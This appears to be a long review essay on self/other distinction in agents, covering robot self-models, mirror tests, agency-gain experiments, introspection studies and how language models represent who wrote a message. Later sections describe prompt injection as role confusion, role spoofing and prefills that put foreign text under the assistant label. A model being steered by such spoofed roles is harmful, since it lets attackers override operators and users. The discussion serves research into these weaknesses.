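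Without any action labels, there is no general way to learn from video which parts of the world an agent controls. If a video shows several people walking past a duck pond, nothing in the images determines which of them is the agent. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gets around this by comparing videos of two agents who behave differently in the same place. The ducks follow the same patterns in both sets of videos, but whatever the agents control follows different ones. The paper proves that this difference is enough under certain assumptions, but demonstrates the method only on a toy problem. Someone also has to sort the videos by agent first, which is a weaker kind of label.

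### Who labels the action

In the standard setting, the designer labels one input channel as the learning system's own actions, and the system learns what depends on that channel. In the maze test, all nine agents moved randomly and looked alike, and AC-State tracked one of them because the researchers had supplied that agent's actions. The same program would have tracked a different agent if they had supplied that agent's actions instead. Empowerment likewise takes the set of actions as given, and Liu and colleagues' method requires the channel to randomise to be specified in advance.

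Animals also have some of this information built in. A cricket, for example, doesn't have to learn which of its neurons drive its wings, because a dedicated cell carries that information to its auditory system. A robot's designer can reasonably use a wire to do the same job. A language model has no such channel while it runs. Role labels mark which text is the model's, but they are an unreliable substitute because a prefill can put text the model didn't write under the model's label.

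## Robots and networks that learn to predict themselves

A robot's learning system usually receives the robot's own commands, so engineers can train it to predict what the robot's body will do. The robot moves at random, records its commands and the resulting sensor readings, and trains a forward model on the pairs. Roboticists call the result a self-model. With it, a robot can test a plan before moving, and engineers don't have to write a simulation of the robot by hand.

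### Learning a body by moving it

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, placed a robot arm among five depth cameras, which measure how far away each visible point is. The arm moved at random while they recorded 7,888 poses. From these recordings a neural network learned a function

d = F(X, A),

where X is a point in space, A is the list of the arm's joint angles, and d is the distance from that point to the arm's surface. If d is zero, the arm would touch the point at those angles. The predicted shape was accurate to about 1% of the size of the workspace. In simulation, the researchers used the self-model to plan routes around an obstacle. It rated 95 routes as free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

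They then unplugged the data cable of one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The self-model kept predicting the shape the commands should have produced, so the gap between its prediction and the cameras' view grew sharply. To find the fault, a program searched for the joint angles that would have produced the shape the cameras recorded, and compared them with the commands. The inferred angle of one joint was always near 90 degrees, whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When the researchers attached a plastic stick to the arm instead, the prediction error also grew, but the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program classified the problem as a change in the arm's shape. In both cases, 50 new examples were enough to retrain the model. The diagnosis was easier than it would be in practice, because the program only had to choose between these two kinds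 of change.

Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used no outside cameras in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*. Their four-legged robot has 12 motors and one camera aimed at the ground. Its self-model takes five recent images and a possible next command, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. The robot compares the predictions for up to 100 commands and carries out the command with the best predicted result.

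To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one leg with another whose lower part they had cut in half. The robot then veered to the right when it should have gone straight. A second network estimated the robot's actual motion from the images alone, and this estimate differed from the self-model's prediction by much more than it had before the damage. The robot moved at random for about 30 minutes to collect 7,000 steps of new data. After retraining on this data, the robot could walk forward again.

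The electric fish uses its prediction errors to detect outside events, whereas these robots use theirs to detect changes in their own bodies. But a shove or a slippery floor could also make a robot's motion differ from the prediction. Hu and colleagues report that their robot could walk on slippery scraps of paper, but not whether its damage detector could distinguish a slip from a broken leg.

### Where self-models fail

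Learning a visual self-model also requires separating the robot from the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues did this by discarding everything outside a fixed region around the arm. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested a later method that picks out the robot by its colour against a white background. Blurring the images or adding noise made the errors in the predicted shape three to five times as large, but the errors returned almost to normal when the images were filtered first.

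Cluttered backgrounds were a more basic problem. When the robot was in front of leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment, the method's outline of it had an overlap score of only 0.15 to 0.25 with the true outline. This score is the area that both outlines cover divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. A network trained to separate robots from backgrounds scored about 0.7.

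Rezvani and colleagues printed the moving parts of their own robot in black plastic and its base in white so that the method would exclude the base. The self-model learned how the black parts moved, but the researchers had already chosen which parts counted as the body.

### Robots in front of mirrors

In mirror experiments, a robot must work out whether something it sees is its own body. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes an early robot that learned the usual delay between a command and the sight of its own movement, and could then recognise its own motion by that delay. *BrainCog* (2022) describes three robots that moved their arms at random in front of the same mirror. The robots looked identical, so they couldn't identify themselves by appearance. Each had learned how the angle of its arm related to the motion it saw, and it identified its own reflection by finding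 the motion that best matched its prediction.

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, combined two such cues. Their robot had already learned which direction of visual motion to expect when it moved its hand left or right. In front of the mirror, it waved at irregular intervals for up to 20 seconds and learned to predict where the moving hand would appear in the image. It then kept waving and added up the evidence that it was causing what it saw. Leaving out constants and treating position as a single number, each observation contributes

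−e² / (2σ²) + ln p.

Here e is the error in the predicted position, σ is the typical size of such errors, and p is the probability, based on the earlier training, that the robot's movement caused motion in the direction it saw. An error three times the typical size makes the first term −4.5, so if the robot is looking at itself, the observation is about 90 times less likely than an exact match.

The researchers tested the robot 10 times in each of 10 positions in front of the mirror. It classified the reflection as itself every time. It never did so when it faced a similar robot making the same movements at different times, or a person trying to copy it. However, Lanillos and colleagues expect that it would mistake another robot for itself if the two moved perfectly in sync. This is the same weakness as in the case of the dead light switch. The mistake is less likely if the robot waves at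 irregular intervals, since another body is unlikely to match its timing by chance.

Kahl and Kopp (2018) use similar cues in a simulation of handwriting, described in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*. They argue that other people's actions and timing are harder to predict than one's own. Such a model would presumably have trouble telling a very predictable partner from itself.

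According to *Robot in the mirror* (2020), researchers largely engineered self-recognition into most of these robots. Lanillos and colleagues' robot learned its predictions, but its designers chose the question, the cues and the rule for answering. The robot also can't pass the test that psychologists use with animals, in which an animal must touch a mark on its body that it can see only in the mirror.

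Most robots don't have such a system, and mirrors can confuse them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested five current robot controllers on eight simulated object-handling tasks. The controllers succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts without mirrors. Adding mirrors lowered success by an average of 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6-Astra, the least affected controller, and 56.7 points for the most affected. Some robots reached for reflections of objects.

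The mirrors were also physical obstacles, so the researchers repeated some trials with plain panels of the same shape. In three of the four comparisons, the panels alone caused most of the drop in success. One controller succeeded in 81 of 120 attempts with nothing added, about 31 with a plain panel and 26 with a mirror. Reflections mattered most in the fourth comparison, which used two mirrors. There, another controller failed only with the mirrors in 42 of 120 matched sets of trials, and only with the panels in 3. Reflections from a mirrored tabletop, which added no obstacle, cut a third controller's success rate from 66.7% to 4.2%. None of the tasks required a robot to recognise itself, so these results aren't evidence that robots mistook their own reflections for other robots.

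### A network that used its action without recording it

The robots' designers built in the comparison between prediction and input. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied how much of the distinction between self and world a small network could develop by learning to predict. The network's world consists of four channels, each a number that varies over time as the sum of two waves and a little noise. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from each step to the next, and at every step it predicts the next value of all four channels.

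The network's action, a, is a number calculated from its internal state. It changes only the first channel:

x₁ = w₁ + 2a,

where w₁ is the value the channel would otherwise have had. In a control version, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same average, the same variance and the same persistence from one step to the next, but didn't depend on the network's state.

Ye then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The network that had chosen its own actions recovered to 74.8% of its normal accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the control. Ye concludes that the network had learned which changes came from its action and was compensating for them.

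The next experiment tested whether the internal state also contained a record of the action. Bursts of action alternated with quiet periods, and Ye labelled the 50 steps after each burst "recently acted". Ye trained the network to represent the difference between acting, having recently acted and being quiet, but a probe recovered only 12.3% of the "recently acted" states. Making the action stronger added just 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe did worse. Ye calls this difference between using an action and representing it the "encoding gap".

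One extra input narrowed the gap. It was a running record of the size of recent actions:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|.

τ is close to 1 when the action has had a size of 1 for a long time. It falls to 0.60 after the action has stopped for 10 steps and to 0.08 after 50 steps. With this input, the probe recovered 56.5% of the "recently acted" states.

Ye compares the input τ to proprioception, the sense of one's own body position and movement. But τ comes directly from the action, so it is closer to an efference copy. It also nearly gives the network the answer, because it is high just after a burst and low in a long quiet period. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a sense of self emerged, though it does suggest that a network may not keep a readable record of its actions unless something feeds that information back to it.

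The network chose its own actions in the first experiment, but a random generator chose them in the probe experiments. The 12.3% therefore measures how well the network remembered a disturbance it hadn't chosen. A network may well be able to use its own action without recording it, but these experiments don't show both the use and the lack of a record in the same setup.

### Does the code for acting last?

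Ye also tested whether a network would keep representing its action after training no longer required it. This experiment used three channels, left out the extra input τ and delayed the action's effect by two steps. The network was trained to represent whether it was acting at that moment, which is easier than remembering a past action. A classifier could read this with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed the training signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the network with real actions but fell to 53.9% in the control, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

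Ye proposes that a network keeps a representation of its own action only if the representation helps with prediction. However, Ye froze all the weights during the extra steps, so the control can't have unlearned a useless representation during them. The control's earlier accuracy may have depended on training that kept adjusting the weights to current conditions. The real network clearly didn't need such adjustments, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was because its representation was useful.

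Both networks formed the representation because their training explicitly required it. An animal or robot might develop one without that requirement, but this experiment can't show that. Most of the results also come from a single run in one very simple world. In a later experiment with the extra input, changing only how fast the network learned to choose actions moved the probe's score between 21.5% and 60.5%. All of these scores are above 12.3%, so the extra input probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

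The study's closest test to a source report used sentences. Ye presented sentences such as "i moved" after bursts of action and "the world changed" during quiet periods. A probe learned to match the two kinds of sentence to the network's states with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% in the control. But the probe made the distinction, and the network never reported anything.

### What agency gain measures

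To measure how much a system's action helps it predict its input, Ye proposes a quantity called agency gain. Two predictors read the same internal state, but only one also receives the action. Agency gain is

A = error without the action − error with the action,

where each error is the squared difference between prediction and observation. Suppose an action adds 1 to the first channel and the internal state gives no hint of it. The predictor without the action misses by 1, so its squared error is 1. The other might miss by only 0.05, giving a squared error of 0.0025. Agency gain is then 0.9975, so knowing the action removes 99.75% of the error. In Ye's network, it removed 84.1% on average over five runs.

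A system can influence its world and still have no agency gain. If it always pushes equally hard, a predictor that isn't given the action learns to expect the push. This happened when Ye trained the network to maximise agency gain directly. Its action settled at an almost constant value, and knowing the action no longer helped. High agency gain also doesn't show that actions are purposeful. Knowing the action removed 98.8% of the error when the actions were random, but 80.7% in the same run after the network had learned to choose them.

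The reduction in error also doesn't require the network to keep a record of its actions. When Ye removed the extra input that had helped the probe, error still fell by 81.1%, almost the same as before. The predictor still received the action directly, so it didn't have to recover the action from the network's state.

The formula also doesn't depend on whose action it is. Agency gain would be positive even if the second predictor received another agent's actions, as long as they affected the channel. As with methods for learning the controllable state, the designer has to specify which actions belong to the system. When Ye's network had to detect another agent's actions from a single shared channel, it recovered less than 3% of the states that followed them.

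An agent can also detect an effect without learning a lasting lesson from it. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, built two versions of an agent with nearly identical agency gain, 0.825 and 0.828. Both avoided a harmful action while they had access to a memory of past events. After Han erased that memory, only the version that had also used the events to update its long-term parameters still avoided the action. This is unsurprising, because the other version had nowhere else to store the lesson, but it confirms that agency gain alone doesn't predict later behaviour.

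### Predicting oneself and recognising oneself

Language models can learn to predict themselves too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own replies, such as what the second character would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, perhaps because they can work out part of a reply internally before answering. But Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure. Song and Mahowald (2025) challenge the broader claim in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of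 Language*. They tested 21 models and found that a model's judgements about language matched its own probabilities no better than those of similar models. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that access is privileged only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same or less computation. They found that models were no better at judging their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked, than at judging another model's. Neither study trained models to predict themselves, so Binder and colleagues' result may still hold for models with such training.

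Much apparent self-knowledge may be general knowledge about AI models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed 12 models the exact questions from various tests of behaviour and asked them to predict their own results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The most capable models predicted AI behaviour better overall, but were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

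Even perfect self-prediction wouldn't be enough to recognise one's own output. Suppose a system has to decide whether it or someone else produced some content, x. By Bayes' rule,

P(own | x) / P(other | x) = [P(x | own) / P(x | other)] × [P(own) / P(other)].

A self-model supplies only P(x | own), the probability that the system would produce content x. To judge whether it did produce x, the system also needs the probability that another source would. Suppose two language models are equally likely at first to have written a text. If both would answer a question with "Paris" 99% of the time, that answer doesn't help identify the author. But if the first would use an unusual phrase 2% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time, the first is 20 times as likely as the second to have written a text containing it. The first model could predict "Paris" far better than the phrase, but only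 the phrase helps it recognise its own writing. Similarly, a robot can predict its reflection perfectly and still be unable to tell it from another robot moving in perfect synchrony.

Training can teach a model to predict another system as if it were predicting itself. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour using questions about what "you" would do, although the correct answers came from Llama.

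## How language models represent who wrote a message

A chat model can tell its own turns from a user's without a self-model, because the chat template gives every message a role label. But the label is only a few tokens at the start of a message, and the model may not carry its meaning forward to the words that follow. Li and colleagues tested this in 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by comparing the same text in an assistant, a user and a system message.

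Each of their 150 texts is a dry description of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page. The texts never use "I" or "you", name a role, or give an instruction. The researchers used each model's chat template and added the same user message after every version of a text, so any difference in activations between versions must come from the label and its formatting.

### The distance ratio

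Call the three versions A, U and S, for assistant, user and system. At a given layer, D(A, U) is the distance between the activations for A and those for U, and likewise for the other pairs. The distance ratio for the assistant version is

R(A) = D(U, S) / [(D(A, U) + D(A, S)) / 2].

If the three versions are equally far apart, R(A) is 1. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 5 units from each, R(A) is 2/5 = 0.4. The same ratio for the user and system versions is 1.43 each, which is the distance between the other two versions, 5, divided by the average of 5 and 2.

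Li and colleagues say a layer carries a "self-index", their name for this kind of source marker, if R(A) is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. They check both the words of the message and the point where the model begins its reply. A model has a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of the network carries one.

R(A) is the smallest ratio exactly when the user and system versions are the closest pair. The criterion therefore measures how often the assistant version is the odd one out. If the roles made no systematic difference, this would happen in about a third of the texts. Even a tiny difference would meet the criterion if it appeared in 60 of the 75 texts, so finding the size of the marker requires other measurements.

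Thirteen models qualify. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was the odd one out at all 64 layers in every held-out text.

The researchers compared the effect of changing the label with the effect of changing an ordinary word. For example, they introduced the same user message as either a hospital's record or a school's record and measured how much this shifted the model's next-token predictions. In the seven models that could also report the source, the shift was typically 8% as large as the shift from changing a user label to an assistant label. In the 12 models without the marker, it was 81% as large, so changing the label affected their predictions only slightly more than changing the noun did.

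The marker also lasts through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the message as in the first. Over the same stretch, the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half, and the difference made by an ordinary word shrank by 61%.

### Asking the model who wrote it

To test whether models could report a message's source, the researchers asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "you" (the model), the user and the system, in varying order. Some models answered immediately and others reasoned first. A model passed if its rate of answering "you" was at least 0.10 higher for the assistant version of the message than for either of the other versions.

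Seven models passed, all of them among the 13 with the marker. If the marker and the report had nothing to do with each other, the probability of this would be

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. The calculation treats the models as independent, which is generous, since two of the seven are versions of gpt-oss and two are versions of Qwen3.8. However, the pattern also held in a second arrangement, in which the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation. Five of the 17 models in that test could report the source, and again all five had the marker. Reasoning didn't make up for a missing marker either. Eight models without one could reason before answering, and they claimed at most 8% of the assistant versions.

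The models counted as "recognising" a message vary widely in how often they do so. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of the assistant versions and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by claiming 17% of the assistant versions and 5% of the system versions. Moonlight-16B-A3B failed, although it gave "you" a probability of 0.66 for the assistant version and at most 0.59 for the others, and favoured the assistant version in 136 of the 150 texts. No layer of Moonlight meets the 80% criterion for a marker, so by that criterion it reports the source faintly without having a marker. With a criterion of 70%, it does have one. The marker and the report both seem to vary in degree, and the evidence indicates that no model reports the source clearly without a fairly consistent marker.

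### Swapping the marker

Li and colleagues then made causal edits in six of the seven models. They tested one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, both with and without reasoning, which makes seven setups. At each layer, they computed how the activations for the assistant version differed from those for the user version in the other 75 texts, and found the eight directions that captured most of the difference. Let B be a matrix with these directions as its columns, x the activations to edit, and y the activations at the same position when the same text has the other label. The edit is

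x_new = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ.

The products xB and yB are the coordinates of the two versions along the chosen directions. With a single direction, if the assistant version had a coordinate of 5 and the user version had a coordinate of 1, the edit would move the activations back by 4 units along that direction and change nothing else.

"Removal" replaces the assistant version's coordinates with those of the user version. In all seven setups, it reduced the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less. The researchers edited the message and the text after it but not the role label, so the models could still have used the label when they began to reply. Evidently they relied on the marker instead. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edit worked mainly through the tokens that close the message, which suggests that the models collect the information there.

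"Installation" does the reverse and gives a user message the coordinates of the assistant version. It made every model attribute the user's message to itself more often, but by very different amounts. In gpt-oss-20b, it closed 60% of the gap between the two versions, which raised the rate of "you" from zero to about 0.46. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it closed only 9% of the gap when the researchers swapped eight directions per layer, and 21% when they swapped 64.

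Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the researchers also swapped eight random directions. This changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15, while removal along the chosen directions changed it by at least 0.17. The two figures are close because they come from different models, and some models rarely said "you" before any intervention. In the Qwen3.8, gpt-oss and GLM models, random swaps had almost no effect. In EXAONE and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, the two with the weakest source reports, random removal closed 21% and 36% of the gap in the first of several trials, so the causal evidence for those two is weaker.

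The edits left other abilities intact. The models still gave the right answer at least 93% of the time when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two unrelated numbers.

### A game that never asks who wrote the message

To test whether the marker affects more than the answer to one odd question, Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game in which the model has to act on the source of a message without being asked about it. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number, and the other tries to guess it. A message then states that whoever wrote it is the setter. If it is an assistant message, the model is the setter and should tell the user to go ahead and guess. If it is a user message, the model should make a guess.

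The researchers decided in advance to exclude models that couldn't play the game without edits. EXAONE and MiMo, for example, nearly always acted as the setter, whoever had made the announcement. The researchers tested the other models under two versions of the instructions. Under the one version that gpt-oss-120b could play, removal reduced the number of games in which it acted as the setter from all 100 to none. In gpt-oss-20b, removal reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 53 percentage points under one version and 36 under the other. Random swaps changed it by at most 2 points.

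Removing the marker had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when it answered without reasoning, even though the same edit had stopped it from claiming to have written a message. Overall, 13 of 18 edits moved the model's role in the predicted direction, and the other five had no effect. The marker therefore affects more than the answer to a direct question, but at least one model must have another way to determine whose announcement it was, perhaps from the label itself.

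### An assigned role, not an author

The researchers, not the tested models, wrote all the texts, so none of the three answers offered for "Who wrote the message?" was strictly correct. A model that "recognises its own messages" in this experiment is agreeing with the label. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites evidence that some models can identify text they really generated, but that ability and the ability to notice a prefill are both separate from agreeing with a label.

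The assistant role can also include several characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When a model took on a persona at a user's request, it kept a core of features associated with the ordinary assistant and added others. That core was absent for characters in stories the model wrote. So a model may represent "the assistant is speaking" separately from the character it is playing, although Danilov and colleagues did not test whom the model would identify as the text's author.

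Some models may track a message's formatting rather than its role. Many chat templates add both a label and other formatting to earlier assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, inserts an empty reasoning block, a pair of tags with nothing between them, before the text. When Li and colleagues left out this block and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability of "you" for assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The internal marker remained at only 9 of the 64 layers, all too early in the network to meet the researchers' criterion. With reasoning on, the marker remained at most layers, and the model still attributed 63% of the assistant messages to itself.

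This problem extends beyond one model, since all seven models that passed the source test have templates that add something to assistant messages, as do 11 of the 13 with the marker. Li and colleagues reply that installing the marker in a user message, which has no such formatting, is enough to make a model claim authorship. That shows that the marker can cause the claim, but not that the label produced the marker.

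Other results show that formatting is only part of the explanation. Preventing later tokens from attending to the extra formatting reduced the claims only from 77% to 61% in gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% in gpt-oss-120b. The marker also appears in phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, which have no extra formatting, though neither can report the source. The best counterexample is Gemma-4-31B, which could report the source when the message answered a user's request, even though its template adds no extra formatting.

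The formatting also makes it harder to tell where the marker comes from. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues suggest that the marker develops when training rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from other input, as in reinforcement learning on agent tasks. But the templates of the two older models also lack the empty reasoning block, so either training or formatting could explain the difference. Testing one model at different stages of training with the same template would isolate the effect of training.

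Other experiments on labels have a similar complication. Chen and colleagues found that models rejected a false claim more often when it appeared under an outside label. In one model, part of the improvement came from setting the claim apart with a boundary that named no role, and adding the role label helped further. The template can also change what a model says about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small models questions about themselves. The models disclaimed feelings or abilities in 53% of their answers when the questions came in a chat template and in 36% when they came as plain text.

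### When style contradicts the label

Li and colleagues used neutral texts to isolate the effect of the label, but real messages also differ in style. Users ask for things, assistants explain, and reasoning models often think in clipped notes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested what models represent when a message's style suggests one source and its label another.

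To keep their probe from learning style, the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. The last of these marks the thinking that a reasoning model writes before its answer. At each layer, a probe learned to identify the label from the activations h of a single token:

P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

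Here wᵣ and bᵣ are the learned weights and constant for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels change the activations.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. When the researchers deleted all the labels, this probability was 83% for the reasoning. When they put the whole conversation under a single user label, it was 85% again, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

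A larger test with 200 conversations and four models gave the same result. Text written by real users registered as user text at 84% to nearly 100% under the correct label and at 76% to 88% under a tool label. The models' answers registered as assistant text at 85% to 98% under a tool label. Each model had generated those answers itself, so this result could reflect a general assistant style or something particular to the model's own writing.

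Results from rewording the text support the style-based explanation. Passages that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning registered as reasoning at 79% under a user label. After another model rephrased them as ordinary prose with the same content, they registered as reasoning at 29% and as user text at 63%.

Position is also a cue, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, whereas a genuine system message that began 100 tokens later scored only 5%.

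Because models trust some roles more than others, people can exploit this kind of confusion.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues find that some models mark the assigned role throughout a message and rely on that marker, but Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the activations. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b identified 78% of neutral texts as its own when they had an assistant label, and none when they had a user label.

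The choice of texts can explain most of it. Li and colleagues write the activations for an assistant message as

h ≈ c + u,

where c depends on the content and u is the marker. For a user message, h ≈ c. Suppose a later step in the network reads the activations along a direction w. It gets w · c + w · u for the assistant version and w · c for the user version. Subtracting one from the other leaves w · u, however large w · c may be. Style is part of the content, so comparing the same text under different labels cannot detect its influence. Ye and colleagues' probe measures the two terms together.

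A made-up example shows how both results could hold in one model. Each text has a score, and the probability that the text is reasoning is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A reasoning label adds 2 to the score and a user label subtracts 2. Neutral text starts at 0, so its probability is 88% under the reasoning label and 12% under the user label. If a text's style adds 4, the probabilities become 99.8% and 88%. The label changes the score by the same amount in both cases, but the styled text is still rated as probably reasoning under a user label.

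The results fit this sum only roughly. In the conversation about tomatoes, the wrong label should have lowered the probability at least a little, but it made no difference. In the larger test, it made a difference of 3 to 12 percentage points for the users' text. The label may count for less when the style is distinctive, instead of adding a fixed amount.

Either way, the activations contain some boundary, since the probes worked only because labels leave a readable trace in neutral text. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it identified the labels accurately on new neutral passages. Their results show that style can outweigh that trace. Li and colleagues' edits show that models use the marker when the text is neutral, but not how much they use it when the style suggests a different writer.

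Ye and colleagues also didn't ask the models who had written the text or edit the activations to see what would change. Their evidence that models use what the probe reads is useful but correlational, because it shows only that the probe's readings predict behaviour. For example, they gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts whose system and user messages contained conflicting instructions. The balance between the system and user probabilities predicted which instruction the model would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the length of the text.

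In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test by asking models where text came from when the cues disagreed. They picked a few words from a conversation and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one condition, a message included text that sounded as if it came from a different role. In the other, the text was random web content that gave no clue to its source, but the formatting was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no mistakes because of content but failed when the formatting was misleading, while content misled GPT-5.4 more often than formatting did.

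They also report that probes trained on single messages, like those Ye and colleagues used, are less consistent than probes trained on whole conversations. The exact percentages in the tomato conversation therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that style matters, which the source reports independently support.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that models use unreliable cues because the label, formatting and style nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so a model can predict text well by relying on any of them. They trained a small network on artificial conversations and found that it attended almost entirely to the content of messages and ignored the labels. After further training on examples with misleading content, it attended to the formatting but still couldn't distinguish real role markers from imitations. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models in which Li and colleagues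 found no marker, was consistently wrong in both conditions of the source test. Training it to resist one kind of misleading cue helped little or not at all with the other.

The role label is also only one of several influences on which instructions a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied how they presented each instruction without changing its wording. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in a real system message than when it came first in a user message under a heading that named the operator. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. These results don't show that the models mistook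 the source, because a model can correctly represent who gave an instruction and still follow a different one.

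## How language models respond to text they generated themselves

A role label can attribute text to a model that didn't write it. To test how models respond to text they did generate, researchers can keep the label the same and change the author. G. and Lindsey did this, measuring how certain each model was about the next token as it processed text from different authors.

### Surprise and entropy

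Surprise is how unlikely the model found a token that arrived. If the model had given that token a probability of p, its surprise is

S = −ln p.

Entropy is how uncertain the model is about the next token before it arrives. It is the average surprise of all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p.

Both use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the surprise is 0.105 nats for the likely token and 2.303 nats for the unlikely one. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. If the two tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 0.693 nats.

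When a model draws tokens from its own probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. Text from elsewhere usually has a different average. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 90% and a second token 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats. An author who chose the second token 40% of the time would produce an average surprise of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984 nats, about three times the entropy. A model that tracked its own surprise would therefore have some evidence that someone else was writing.

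### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey had five instruct models, which are trained to act as assistants, answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all five sets of answers as assistant text. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This rules out the explanation that one model's text is simply easier to continue, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

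The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other text is modest. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text, but those texts also differ in subject, style and formatting. When the questions and the format were the same, the largest models' entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. For Llama, this difference was largest when the text had an assistant label, but it remained under a user label and with no chat template.

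Models with about 2 billion parameters had no advantage on their own text, but the advantage grew steadily with size up to about 70 billion parameters. G. and Lindsey tested only two or three models of each size, from several developers, so differences in training may account for part of the trend.

The base version of Llama, which has had only pretraining, had nearly the same entropy on the instruct version's answers as on other models' answers. Those answers weren't the base model's own, so this comparison alone doesn't show that base models lack the effect. A test of OLMo-3 32B is more informative, because its developers released copies from each stage of training and each copy processed text that it had generated itself:

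- The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, produced the advantage only under the assistant label. In the other two formats, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on the others'.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, extended the advantage to all three formats.
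- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it a little further, mainly outside the assistant's turn.

The first two of these training methods are off-policy, meaning that the model doesn't learn from text it generates during training. A model can therefore come to treat its own text differently without being trained on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns, so more of its tokens are unsurprising, which makes it more confident still. Because the stages came in a fixed order, the test doesn't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone.

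### How a surprising token changes the next prediction

That explanation holds only if unsurprising tokens lower a model's entropy. To test this, G. and Lindsey added one of the model's possible next tokens to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the following prediction, H′. They varied the surprise by choosing likely tokens on some trials and unlikely ones on others.

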